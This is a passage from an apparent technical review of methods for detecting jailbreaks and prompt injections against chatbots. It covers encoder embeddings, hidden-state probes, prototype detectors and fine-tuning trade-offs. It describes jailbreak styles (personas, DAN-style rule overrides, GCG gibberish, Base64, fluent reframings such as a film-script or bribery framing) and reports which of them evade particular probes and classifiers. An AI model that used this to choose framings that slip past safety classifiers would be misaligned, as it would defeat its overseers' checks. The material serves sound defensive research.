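Encoders for search usually get further training on pairs of texts that belong together. Reimers and Gurevych used about a million sentence pairs with labels for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, used a contrastive loss, which pulls matching texts together and pushes other texts apart. For a batch of N pairs, the loss for text i is

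ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺) / τ) ]

Here hᵢ⁺ is the embedding of the text that matches text i, sim is cosine similarity, j runs over the N pairs, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ = 0.1, there are two pairs, and a text has a similarity of 0.5 with its match and 0.4 with the other pair's text. The loss is 0.31. If training lowers the similarity with the other pair's text to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.05. Repeating this over many batches spreads the embeddings out of the narrow cone, which is why cosine similarity works much better afterwards.

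The result depends on which texts the model is trained to match. Gao and colleagues' model scored 81.8 on a similarity benchmark when trained on duplicate questions from Quora, and 84.9 when trained on pairs in which one sentence implies the other. They note that the Quora pairs share more words (60%, against 39%), so a model can probably match them while relying less on meaning. Training the model to also place contradictory sentences far apart raised the score to 86.2.

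Training on pairs can also make a vector worse for some tasks. In the table above, Sentence-BERT beats plain BERT on average but is about three points worse at identifying question types. The Universal Sentence Encoder does best on that task, and Reimers and Gurevych suggest its training on question-answering data helped. Gao and colleagues found that keeping masked-word prediction as a side task improved their vectors for classification, which fits the idea that contrastive training discards some useful information.

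Search encoders like Galinkin and Sablotny's are trained on pairs of texts, which requires them to represent what a text is about and what it asks for. This training doesn't require any notion of an attack, but "an AI that ignores its rules" is a topic like any other, so the encoder tends to place prompts about it near each other.

### What sets jailbreaks apart

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, looked for the words that characterise jailbreaks. They used KeyBERT, a program that embeds a text and its individual words with the same encoder and picks the words closest to the text. The encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the three in Ayub and Majumdar's study. The analysis is more relevant here than an ordinary word count because it selects words by how well they match the text's embedding.

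Unlike an ordinary prompt about soup or a spreadsheet, a jailbreak often refers to the model itself and to the company whose rules the model is supposed to ignore. Hawkins and colleagues call this reflexivity. The most common keywords in jailbreaks included "chatgpt" (237), "ai" (133), "openai" (107), "prompt" (75), "dan" (62), "character" (55), "ethics" (44) and "guidelines" (32). "ChatGPT" was also a keyword of ordinary prompts, but references to OpenAI were more typical of jailbreaks.

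Personas are another sign of a jailbreak. Among the jailbreaks that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, character role-play was the most common pattern, with 112 examples, followed by claims that the model is a superior version of itself, with 38.

Prompt length probably affects the embedding too, even though averaging divides by the number of tokens. An average over 500 tokens varies less from prompt to prompt than an average over 20, so long prompts should be closer to the centre of the embedding space. Jailbreaks on Reddit were nearly three times as long as ordinary prompts, so a classifier could use this effect to separate them without using their content.

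Of the 1,483 jailbreaks in Hawkins and colleagues' sources, 1,405 come from Shen and colleagues' collection, written when ChatGPT was the usual target. Someone attacking a different chatbot has no reason to mention OpenAI or DAN. Talk of rules and ethics may remain a sign of jailbreaks for longer than particular names. It's unclear how much of the signal goes beyond vocabulary, since classifiers using only weighted word counts beat those using frozen BERT vectors in the same study.

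### Attacks without these signs

Hawkins and colleagues left out prompts in other languages and jailbreaks made of seemingly random characters, and their hand-labelled set has no attacks disguised as translation tasks, so their keywords describe mostly one style of attack. GCG attacks have no persona and don't mention rules. Their gibberish is unusual enough that an embedding may well reflect it, but a classifier trained only on role-play may not recognise it as an attack. Base64 is harder for a small encoder. If the encoder can't decode the payload, its embedding can reflect the presence of a strange string but not the request it contains.

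Fluent rewrites may be the hardest jailbreaks to detect. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that keep a harmful goal and change only how the prompt presents it. One example asks for a film script in which a character explains step by step how to cheat in an online exam. In another, a friend asks a trusted adviser how to proceed with what is evidently a bribe, and the prompt tells the model not to use the word "bribery". Neither mentions an AI or its rules. A harmless request from a novelist could have almost the same topic and form, so there may be little difference for a general-purpose embedding to capture.

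### Reading the chatbot's own hidden states

The chatbot under attack may hold information that a small encoder lacks. If the chatbot can decode Base64 or understand a rare language, its hidden states should reflect what the request means. Safety training adds to this information, because a model that refuses some requests and answers others has to compute a difference between them.

That difference should be easiest to find at the last token of the prompt, because this token's final-layer state draws on the whole prompt and determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Those probabilities are softmax(We), where e is the state, W is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A prompt that will probably get "Sorry" must therefore have a different e from one that will probably get "Sure".

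*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu et al., 2024) tested whether last-token hidden states in five chat models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-4 wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, turning "how to steal personal information" into "how to protect personal information", for example. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers on hidden states, using 400 of these prompts and holding out 30% for testing. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth of 32 layers.

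They also took the direction from the average harmful state to the average harmless one and converted it into words with the output matrix. One end gave "Sure" and "certain", and the other gave "cannot" and "Sorry". The probe may therefore detect the coming refusal as much as the harm.

This is a problem for jailbreak detection because a successful jailbreak changes this part of the computation, so the model's final state may look like its final state for a harmless request. Detection would then depend on whether the states in earlier layers still distinguish the two.

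### Do jailbreaks look harmful in early layers or late ones?

In an influential early study, *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) plotted the hidden states of 60 harmless prompts, 60 plain harmful requests and 60 jailbreaks made with GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and TAP. In layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks were close to the harmful requests. By layer 12 the jailbreaks had moved slightly towards the harmless prompts, and by layers 28 and 32 they had moved much further.

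The samples were small, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, AdvBench and AlpacaEval. Some of the early separation could reflect differences in topic and phrasing between those datasets. A jailbreak that contains an AdvBench-style request would then be close to the AdvBench prompts whether or not the model represented the request as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues' larger test used 5,082 real user prompts from ToxicChat, 384 of them harmful. For each layer, they trained classifiers to separate the harmless prompts from the harmful ones that the chatbot refused. They then applied the classifiers to the harmful prompts that the chatbot failed to refuse, which would be 82 for Llama 2 and 244 for Vicuna. Accuracy stayed above 80% up to layer 12 and was lower in later layers. This figure covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers flagged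 harmless ones. Some of the prompts may also have been plain harmful requests that the chatbot failed to refuse, rather than jailbreaks.

He et al. found nearly the opposite pattern. They applied their probes to seven kinds of jailbreak, and in roughly the first ten layers the probes classified most of them as safe. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified AutoDAN and PAIR attacks as harmful by the final layers, but they classified ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception attacks as safe throughout. These three wrap a request in a form-filling task, a piece of code and nested fiction, respectively.

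The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. The probes trained by He and colleagues reached high accuracy only after about layer 10, so when a probe on an earlier layer classifies a prompt as safe, that is weak evidence that it is. Their training prompts were also closely matched in wording, which removes the easy differences that could have helped detection in Zhao and colleagues' early layers. The studies don't support a general rule that jailbreaks are detectable in early layers but hidden in late ones. The best layer seems to depend on the attack and on the examples used to train the probe.

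### Does the model need safety training?

In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) tested GPT-J and Mamba-2, which have had no safety training. They compressed GPT-J's hidden states for 240 prompts and Mamba-2's for 400, and trained several classifiers on the compressed states.

Using the outputs of GPT-J's attention blocks, which combine information across tokens, a random forest reached an F1 of 0.85 in layer 4, 0.93 in layer 16 and 0.95 in layer 26. A linear classifier scored 0.77 at every layer tested, so a linear boundary did not always separate jailbreaks from other prompts easily. For the comparable component in Mamba-2, F1 peaked at about 0.93 in the middle layers and fell to about 0.80 near the end. With so few prompts, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between layers could easily be due to chance.

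In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis extended the work to eight models. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and three were also trained to follow instructions. The other two were a Mamba model and an "abliterated" Llama, whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Jailbreaks were separable in all eight, from early layers on. The difference therefore doesn't require safety training, although safety training could still make it larger or more useful.

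The prompts were mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, with no GCG or PAIR attacks. Text encoders also detect these traits, so it isn't surprising that a base model does. Kadali and Papalexakis take the early separation as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after processing the prompt. A simpler explanation is that early layers mainly represent wording, and these jailbreaks are worded distinctively.

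### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Even showing that the information is present requires testing the probe on held-out prompts, because with 4,096 entries per vector and a few hundred prompts, a linear boundary can separate almost any two groups in the training data, including groups assigned at random.

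He et al. provide a case in which a model detects a jailbreak but still complies. For some successful PAIR attacks, the hidden states decoded to words of refusal through to the final layer. The researchers note that a model can begin with a refusal and then drift into a harmful answer.

Testing whether a model uses some information requires changing its computation. Kadali and Papalexakis took the abliterated Llama and skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and spoiled 8 answers.

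These results are weaker evidence than they might seem. Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated or incoherent responses to jailbreaks as successes, and skipping enough layers will make any model produce such output. The model still answered harmless prompts largely because the classifiers seldom flagged them. Kadali and Papalexakis don't report a comparison with skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers, which would help show whether the skipped layers had a special role. They do say that separability is not evidence that a layer causes the behaviour.

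### Separating the goal from the framing

If a prompt consists of a goal and a framing, a separate vector for each would be useful. Farzam and colleagues try to extract both vectors from the hidden states of a frozen chatbot. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts so that some shared a goal but had different framings, and others shared a framing but had different goals. The dataset has 6,269 prompts, including the plain, unframed requests.

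They then trained a small network with two outputs, one for the goal and one for the framing. A contrastive loss pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal, and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing. A second penalty discourages the two outputs from pointing in similar directions. A third penalises errors in reconstructing the original hidden state from the two vectors, so that the network doesn't throw away information.

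The separation between goal and framing is only partial. Farzam and colleagues measured it with η², the share of a vector's variation associated with a given label. In Llama-3-8B, the goal vector has an η² of 0.37 for the goal and 0.18 for the framing. The framing vector is less distinct, with 0.22 for the framing and 0.18 for the goal, so it carries almost as much information about what the prompt asks for as about how it asks. They also found that the goal and framing signals peak at different layers.

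Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It learns what normal framing looks like from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that deviates from this more than 95% of harmless ones do. That implies a false positive rate of about 5%, or about 50,000 false alarms a day on the imagined service.

Accuracy varied a lot between chatbots and layers. With Llama-2-7B, it was 0.58 using the final layer and 0.80 using a layer selected with harmless and harmful examples. Selecting a layer this way also raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.94 with Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.76 with Llama-3-8B. Farzam and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulties in training the network on some layers.

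Because FrameShield doesn't depend on the goal, it should in principle catch a harmful request in an odd framing even if it has never encountered that request. But for the same reason, it has no principled way to avoid flagging a harmless request in an odd framing, such as the novelist's, since the framing that makes a jailbreak work isn't what makes it harmful.

### Encoder or hidden state?

A company that runs its own chatbot needs very little extra computation to run a logistic regression on a hidden state, because the chatbot computes hidden states anyway. Running a separate encoder on every prompt takes some extra computation, though not much. In 2019, Reimers and Gurevych measured Sentence-BERT processing about 2,000 short sentences a second on a single graphics processor and 83 a second without one.

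Someone who can only use a closed model through a paid interface usually can't see its hidden states. They can run an open model alongside it and probe that, but this gives up the main advantages of probing the chatbot itself. An 8-billion-parameter open model has about 70 times as many parameters as the standard BERT, and its hidden states reflect how it processes the prompt, not how the chatbot under attack does.

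Hidden-state detectors are also tied to one model. When a company replaces its chatbot, the entries of the new hidden states have different meanings, so the company has to choose a layer and train the probe again. Training FrameShield's network for a 7-billion-parameter model takes a few hours on one high-end processor, according to Farzam and colleagues. An encoder-based detector works the same way whichever chatbot it protects, so one detector can serve several. It can also block a prompt before the chatbot starts, whereas a probe has to wait until the chatbot has processed the prompt up to the probe's layer.

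## What does fine-tuning the encoder add?

Fine-tuning continues the encoder's training on labelled prompts, which changes the embeddings, whereas training a classifier on a frozen encoder leaves them as they are. Fine-tuning usually improves detection a lot on prompts similar to the training data. It's much less clear that it helps with unfamiliar attacks, and there is a theoretical reason to think it can make a detector worse at catching them.

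The logistic-regression score from earlier, with the encoder's weights θ made explicit, is

p = σ(w · e_θ(x) + b)

where e_θ(x) is the embedding of prompt x. If the encoder is frozen, training adjusts only w and b, which is 769 numbers for the standard version of BERT. End-to-end fine-tuning adjusts θ as well, to reduce the same penalty, and that adds about 110 million numbers. Contrastive fine-tuning also changes θ, but its loss compares pairs of embeddings and doesn't involve a classifier. A simple rule, such as the distance to a few prototypes, can then give the verdict.

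Training also takes more computing power with fine-tuning, and the owner has to recompute every stored embedding after each change to θ.

### Frozen BERT, fine-tuned BERT and word counts

Hawkins and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned BERT on the same jailbreak data. They ran each method 30 times, each time with a new random split into training and test prompts. They also tried TF-IDF, which uses no embeddings. It counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to words that appear in fewer prompts. A word's score is usually its count in the prompt times log(N / n), where N is the number of prompts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

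The table shows averages over the 30 runs. LightGBM is a program for boosted trees, and Extra Trees is a variant of random forest.

| Input | Classifier | AUROC | Accuracy | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | Extra Trees | 0.904 | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| Frozen BERT | LightGBM | 0.906 | 84.0% | 21.5% |
| Frozen BERT | Logistic regression | 0.912 | 83.8% | 18.9% |
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 0.954 | 88.7% | 15.1% |
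| TF-IDF | Extra Trees | 0.986 | 96.5% | 4.2% |
| TF-IDF | LightGBM | 0.987 | 94.7% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Its own output layer | 0.997 | 98.4% | 1.7% |

Hawkins and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, but we can estimate them because accuracy is an average of the share of jailbreaks caught and the share of harmless prompts allowed, weighted by how common each type of prompt is. If 10% to 50% of the test prompts were jailbreaks, frozen BERT with logistic regression flagged 13% to 16% of harmless prompts, TF-IDF with LightGBM 4% to 5%, and fine-tuned BERT about 1.5%. On the imagined service with a million prompts a day, even the fine-tuned model would block roughly 15,000 harmless prompts while stopping 983 attacks.

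Counting words works better than using a frozen pretrained language model here. TF-IDF has a separate entry for each word, so a classifier can put a large weight on "DAN" or "OpenAI". Frozen BERT has to fit the whole prompt into 768 numbers that were not designed for detecting jailbreaks, and one telling word may hardly change them. This suggests that vocabulary is enough to identify most jailbreaks in this dataset. It also makes the fine-tuned model's 0.997 less impressive, since word counts reach 0.987 without any language model.

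The comparison doesn't show that frozen embeddings in general are worse than word counts, because raw BERT is a weak choice of encoder and Hawkins and colleagues didn't test frozen embeddings from a model trained for search. Still, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), a chess case study, found the same ranking on an unrelated task with a better encoder. Logistic regression on embeddings from a frozen sentence encoder did clearly worse than TF-IDF on familiar data.

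### Copies on both sides of the split

Hawkins and colleagues enlarged their dataset with altered copies of prompts, made by translating prompts into Spanish and back, then replacing some words with synonyms. This is a reasonable way to train a detector to handle varied wording. But if the original is in the training set and its copy is in the test set, the detector can score well by recognising a prompt it has effectively been trained on.

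They don't say whether they kept each original and its copy together when splitting the data, but there is some evidence that they made the copies before the split. Their table of hand-labelled jailbreaks has thirteen types with at least one example, and all thirteen counts are even, which would be quite a coincidence unless they counted each original together with one copy. If they then put a random 80% of all prompts in the training set, about 80% of the test prompts would have had their original or copy there.

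A leak like this would probably help some methods more than others. Fine-tuned BERT can use its 110 million weights to memorise particular prompts, and tree-based classifiers can memorise distinctive combinations of words. Logistic regression on 768 numbers has less capacity to memorise. The leak could therefore have exaggerated the advantage of fine-tuning, though it's hard to say by how much. A simple solution is to give each pair of near-duplicates a shared label and keep both on the same side of the split, as Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) did for prompt injections in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*.

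Hawkins and colleagues also tested detection on types of jailbreak left out of training. They ran this test only with fine-tuned BERT, so it can't show whether a frozen encoder generalises better or worse.

### Pulling harmful prompts together

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, by Yan Qiu and Yuanyuan Li, presents a detector called JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference). Qiu and Li use contrastive learning to fine-tune all-mpnet-base-v2, an open sentence encoder, on about 16,000 pairs of prompts. A pair counts as similar if both prompts are harmful or both are harmless, and as dissimilar if only one is harmful.

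Training uses the CoSENT loss. For a batch with a set P⁺ of like pairs and a set P⁻ of unlike pairs, it is

L = log [ 1 + Σₚ Σₙ exp(λ(sₙ − sₚ)) ]

Here p runs over the like pairs, n runs over the unlike pairs, s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings in a pair, and λ is a constant. The loss is large when an unlike pair is more similar than a like pair. Suppose λ = 10 and the batch has one like pair with a similarity of 0.5 and one unlike pair with a similarity of 0.6. The loss is then log(1 + e¹) = 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0003.

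The loss used in *SimCSE* compares each text's similarity to its match with its similarity to the other texts in the batch. CoSENT compares every like pair with every unlike pair, even if they have no prompts in common. It only requires like pairs to be more similar than unlike pairs, not to reach any particular similarity.

Fine-tuning changes what the embedding represents. An encoder trained for search should put a request for bomb-making instructions near a question about the history of explosives, because they share a topic. JDPI's training moves those two apart and moves the bomb request closer to other harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. The training therefore targets harm rather than the jailbreak framing around a request. Qiu and Li test the detector on WildJailbreak using only adversarial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, so it has to distinguish them by the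 underlying request.

### From clusters to a score

After fine-tuning, Qiu and Li divide the harmful training prompts into between 4 and 12 clusters, do the same separately for the harmless ones, and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For a new prompt, they find the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest harmless one, d_b. A softmax turns these into a score:

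p = exp(−d_h / T) / [exp(−d_h / T) + exp(−d_b / T)]

Suppose each class has two prototypes. The harmful prototypes are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the harmless ones are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the new prompt's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). Its similarities to the harmful prototypes are 0.8 and 0.96, so d_h = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Its similarities to the harmless ones are 0.6 and 0, so d_b = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With T = 0.5, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.72)) = 0.67. With T = 0.1, it is 0.97.

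The score depends only on (d_b − d_h) / T, so changing T doesn't affect which of two prompts scores higher and has no effect on AUROC. Qiu and Li choose both T and the threshold on validation data, but together these set a single cutoff on the difference between the distances, d_b − d_h.

The rule is also similar to logistic regression. If each class had one prototype and all vectors had length 1, d_b − d_h would equal z · (μ_h − μ_b), where z is the prompt's embedding and μ_h and μ_b are the prototypes. This is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, like the one logistic regression computes. With several prototypes per class, the boundary can bend.

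### How much did the fine-tuning contribute?

Qiu and Li evaluated JDPI on four datasets. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts. BeaverTailsQA contains question-answer pairs, with labels that depend on both the question and the answer. TomGibbs contains attacks that use word-substitution ciphers, both as complete prompts and as conversations. Qiu and Li compared JDPI with logistic regression trained on the same fine-tuned embeddings. The "before" column shows the accuracy implied by the gains they report.

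| Dataset | Prototypes, before fine-tuning | Prototypes, after | Classifier, after | AUROC after, prototypes / classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 0.986 / 0.987 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 0.990 / 0.991 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 0.877 / 0.894 |
| TomGibbs (complete prompts) | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% | 0.964 / 0.958 |

Fine-tuning raised the prototype method's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points. The classifier improved less, by 3.8 to 12.6 points, probably because it could already put more weight on the useful entries of the original embedding. Most of the improvement thus comes from changing the encoder. After fine-tuning, the choice between prototypes and a classifier makes little difference, except on TomGibbs. There, both methods flagged about 11% of harmless prompts, but the prototypes missed 9.9% of harmful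 ones and the classifier missed 1.2%, even though the prototypes had a slightly higher AUROC.

Qiu and Li present it as an advantage that prototypes need less labelled data. On WildGuardMix, JDPI used 15,846 labelled examples and the classifier used 51,846, because they gave the classifier a separate training set of 36,000. But they don't report how the classifier performs with fewer examples. Logistic regression on embeddings that are already well separated might need only a few hundred, so the difference may come more from how they designed the experiment than from the prototypes.

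The accuracies also depend on a threshold chosen to maximise accuracy on data that is about half harmful. On WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, both methods flagged 4% to 5% of harmless prompts, far too many for a service where attacks are rare. Qiu and Li don't report how many attacks either method would catch at a much lower false-positive rate.

Whether fine-tuning improves detection depends on what the contrastive loss rewards, and tighter clusters don't always help. In a second stage of training, Qiu and Li tried to separate the harmful prompts into distinct subgroups as well as separating harmful from harmless prompts. On WildGuardMix, five rounds of this training made the harmful subgroups much tighter but moved the harmful and harmless prompts closer together, and JDPI's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961.

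### The classifier that flagged every conversation

Qiu and Li replayed the 896 test conversations in TomGibbs one user turn at a time, counting a conversation as blocked if a detector flagged any turn. When each turn was scored together with the turns before it, the classifier flagged every conversation, including the harmless ones. JDPI flagged 95.8% of the harmful conversations and 22.0% of the harmless ones.

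The prototypes' clear lead here is mostly due to thresholds. Both methods kept the thresholds that suited complete prompts, but the opening turns of a conversation are shorter and contain only part of the instructions, so their scores can be quite different. Each extra turn also adds another chance of a false alarm.

Results from earlier stages of the same training support this reading. After the first stage, JDPI also flagged every conversation, with a threshold of 0.25. By the final round, its threshold had risen to 0.60. After the fourth round of the second stage, the classifier was more accurate than JDPI (87.6% against 83.5%). Because the advantage appears and disappears between rounds, it isn't good evidence about the two designs. A fairer test would set each threshold on partial conversations.

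Even after fine-tuning, JDPI did not reliably distinguish harmful words from harmful intent. The TomGibbs test set includes 168 entirely harmless conversations and 160 that contain harmful or toxic words but have harmless goals. When its input included the earlier turns, JDPI flagged none of the first group and 45% of the second.

### Twelve transfers between datasets

To test generalisation, Qiu and Li trained on each dataset and tested on the other three without adjustment, for twelve transfers in total. On average, the prototypes were slightly more accurate than the classifier (71.9% against 70.3%). They had a lower mean false-positive rate (33% against 47%) but missed more harmful examples (26% against 17%).

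The two methods have similar AUROCs (0.769 and 0.764), so they seem to rank examples almost equally well and differ only in their thresholds. Qiu and Li instead take the higher accuracy as a sign of greater robustness. Nearly three quarters of the difference in false-positive rates comes from the three transfers that start from TomGibbs, where the classifier flagged 72% to 91% of harmless examples.

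Both methods got much worse when the dataset changed. Two of the twelve transfers are between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which share some prompts. Across the other ten, the mean AUROC is 0.73 for prototypes and 0.72 for the classifier. Trained on WildJailbreak and tested on BeaverTailsQA, the classifier scored 0.595, not much better than guessing. Some of the drop is because the datasets define harm differently. BeaverTailsQA labels the question and answer together, so a detector could correctly judge a question harmful and still disagree with the label.

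Qiu and Li report these transfer results only for fine-tuned encoders, not frozen ones, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning helped or hurt generalisation.

JDPI beat Llama Guard 3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta that Qiu and Li used as an outside baseline, on all four datasets, by 0.17 to 0.31 in AUROC. But JDPI had been fine-tuned on examples from each dataset, while Llama Guard was used as released. The ten transfers without shared prompts are a fairer comparison, because neither detector was adapted to the test data. JDPI has the higher AUROC in six of them and Llama Guard in four.

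### Why the NVIDIA comparison doesn't settle it

Hawkins and colleagues' result doesn't really conflict with Galinkin and Sablotny's suggestion that frozen search embeddings work better than fine-tuned detectors, because the fine-tuned detectors in the NVIDIA study were trained on different data from the forests.

Training data alone can make a very large difference to detection rates. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2, the successor to one of the detectors that Galinkin and Sablotny compared with their own, on prompt injections. As released, it caught 13.6% of them. After three passes through training data from the same source as the test set, it caught 92.9%, with no change in its architecture. A classifier trained on that data would therefore have looked much better than the released version, whether or not its encoder was frozen.

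A fair test of fine-tuning keeps the training prompts and the encoder the same, and changes only whether the encoder's weights are updated. Hawkins and colleagues ran this test on raw BERT, and Qiu and Li ran something close to it on a sentence encoder. The fine-tuned encoder performed better than the frozen one in both studies, but both took their test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts.

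### How fine-tuning can distort features

An influential argument for freezing the encoder comes from research on images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that fine-tuning can damage the parts of an encoder that the training data don't use.

As a toy example, suppose each prompt has two traits: x₁, the amount of role-play, and x₂, the amount of encoded text. The encoder's embedding is a single number, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the classifier multiplies by v to get a danger score. The correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 2 would give the correct score for every prompt. But the training set has only role-play attacks, so x₂ is always 0.

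If the encoder is frozen, training gives v = 2. An encoded attack with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 then gets the correct score of 2, even though the training data contained no such attacks.

Fine-tuning normally starts with an untrained classifier, here v = 0, and changes both v and b₁. It doesn't change b₂, because b₂ doesn't affect the training scores. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1. Training ends when v × b₁ = 2, and solving the two equations gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Role-play attacks get the correct score, but the encoded attack gets only 1.25. With a threshold of 1.5, the fine-tuned detector would miss the encoded attack, which the frozen one catches.

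Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the frozen model's error on data sufficiently different from the training set becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's. Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't prevent this. Fine-tuning does better on data like the training set, because it can correct flaws in the pretrained features.

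They then tested the prediction on image classifiers. On familiar images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and a frozen encoder averaged 82.9%. On ten sets of unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and a frozen encoder 66.2%. Fine-tuning was more accurate on only two of the ten, both designed to closely resemble the training data. It could also do better on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were poor.

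Their remedy is to train the classifier on the frozen encoder first, then fine-tune everything. In the toy example, the second step would start from v = 2, where the training error is already zero, so nothing would change. On the image datasets, the two-step method scored 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, better than either method alone. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that it was also more robust than plain fine-tuning for language models, and usually changed their features less.

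It's unclear how far the argument applies to jailbreak detectors. It assumes that the pretrained features already suit the task, but raw BERT's features evidently didn't suit Hawkins and colleagues' data very well. The proof also doesn't cover JDPI's fine-tuning, which applies the CoSENT loss directly to the embeddings rather than starting from an untrained classifier. The worry is still reasonable, because contrastive training can also reshape the embeddings of familiar attacks without moving those of unfamiliar ones.

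### Tests on safety classifiers

Some recent results are in the direction Kumar and colleagues would predict. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained three detectors on the same 31,998 texts, half of which had a prompt injection inserted in the middle. Two of them, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2, were small encoders fine-tuned end to end. The third, PIShield, was a logistic regression with 4,097 weights on a hidden state from a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

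| Detector after training | Injections caught | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless Wikipedia texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, fine-tuned | 94.5% | 4.9% | 39.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned | 92.9% | 4.7% | 47.2% |
| PIShield, frozen model | 99.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Both fine-tuned encoders learned to associate Wikipedia text with jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the harmless Wikipedia articles after one pass through the training data, but 31% after two passes and 47% after three. Its overall F1 rose slightly over the three passes, so someone choosing the version with the highest F1 would have picked the one with the most false alarms on Wikipedia.

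Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from fine-tuning small encoders end to end. But PIShield's model is about 30 to 40 times as large as the other two, and a larger model may represent injections more clearly. They didn't test the small encoders frozen or the large model fine-tuned. Freezing the model also doesn't guarantee generalisation. Before retraining, the released PIShield flagged 48% of the harmless texts, including nearly 98% of those from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

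*PromptSleuth* (2025) reports that a small language model fine-tuned on known prompt injections reached an F1 of 0.985 but did significantly worse on new styles of injection. Without a frozen model tested on the same styles, we can't tell whether fine-tuning caused the drop. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* also found that existing safety methods often do poorly outside the data they were adapted to, but that a light classifier on the last token's final hidden state was robust.

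*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compares detectors on actual jailbreaks and controls for model size. The researchers trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included disguises left out of training and about 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. The researchers compared probes on a large frozen model with versions of that model in which they retrained only the last layer, the last few layers, or every layer. They also fine-tuned several smaller models.

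Full fine-tuning of the large model worked best, but retraining a single layer gave most of the benefit, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The two best probes on the frozen model were weaker, performing about as well as fully fine-tuned models that took 2% to 9% as much compute to run. So for models of equal size, fine-tuning did not worsen detection of these partly unfamiliar attacks, contrary to what the feature-distortion argument might suggest.

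The same experiment suggests that scores on familiar data can be misleading. Models with only a few retrained layers had a much higher validation loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the test set, so anyone choosing between them by validation loss would have underrated the partly retrained models.

None of the attackers in that study was trying to fool these detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two smaller fine-tuned models, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) whose attempts had never been used for training. These detectors read the chatbot's reply as well as the prompt, so they had more information than a prompt filter. When each detector's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, the probe missed fewer attacks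 than the smaller fine-tuned model and almost matched the larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe was trained with an improved method and used every layer of Sonnet 4.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the fine-tuned Haiku model worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two fine-tuned models. The probe's scores were less correlated with Haiku's than the two fine-tuned models' scores were with each other, which suggests that a frozen and a fine-tuned model tend to miss different attacks. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test set, so the reported gain is probably a little too high, though equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the fine-tuned models did, a weakness that was not visible at the 0.1% setting.

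## How well do detectors recognise attack families left out of training?

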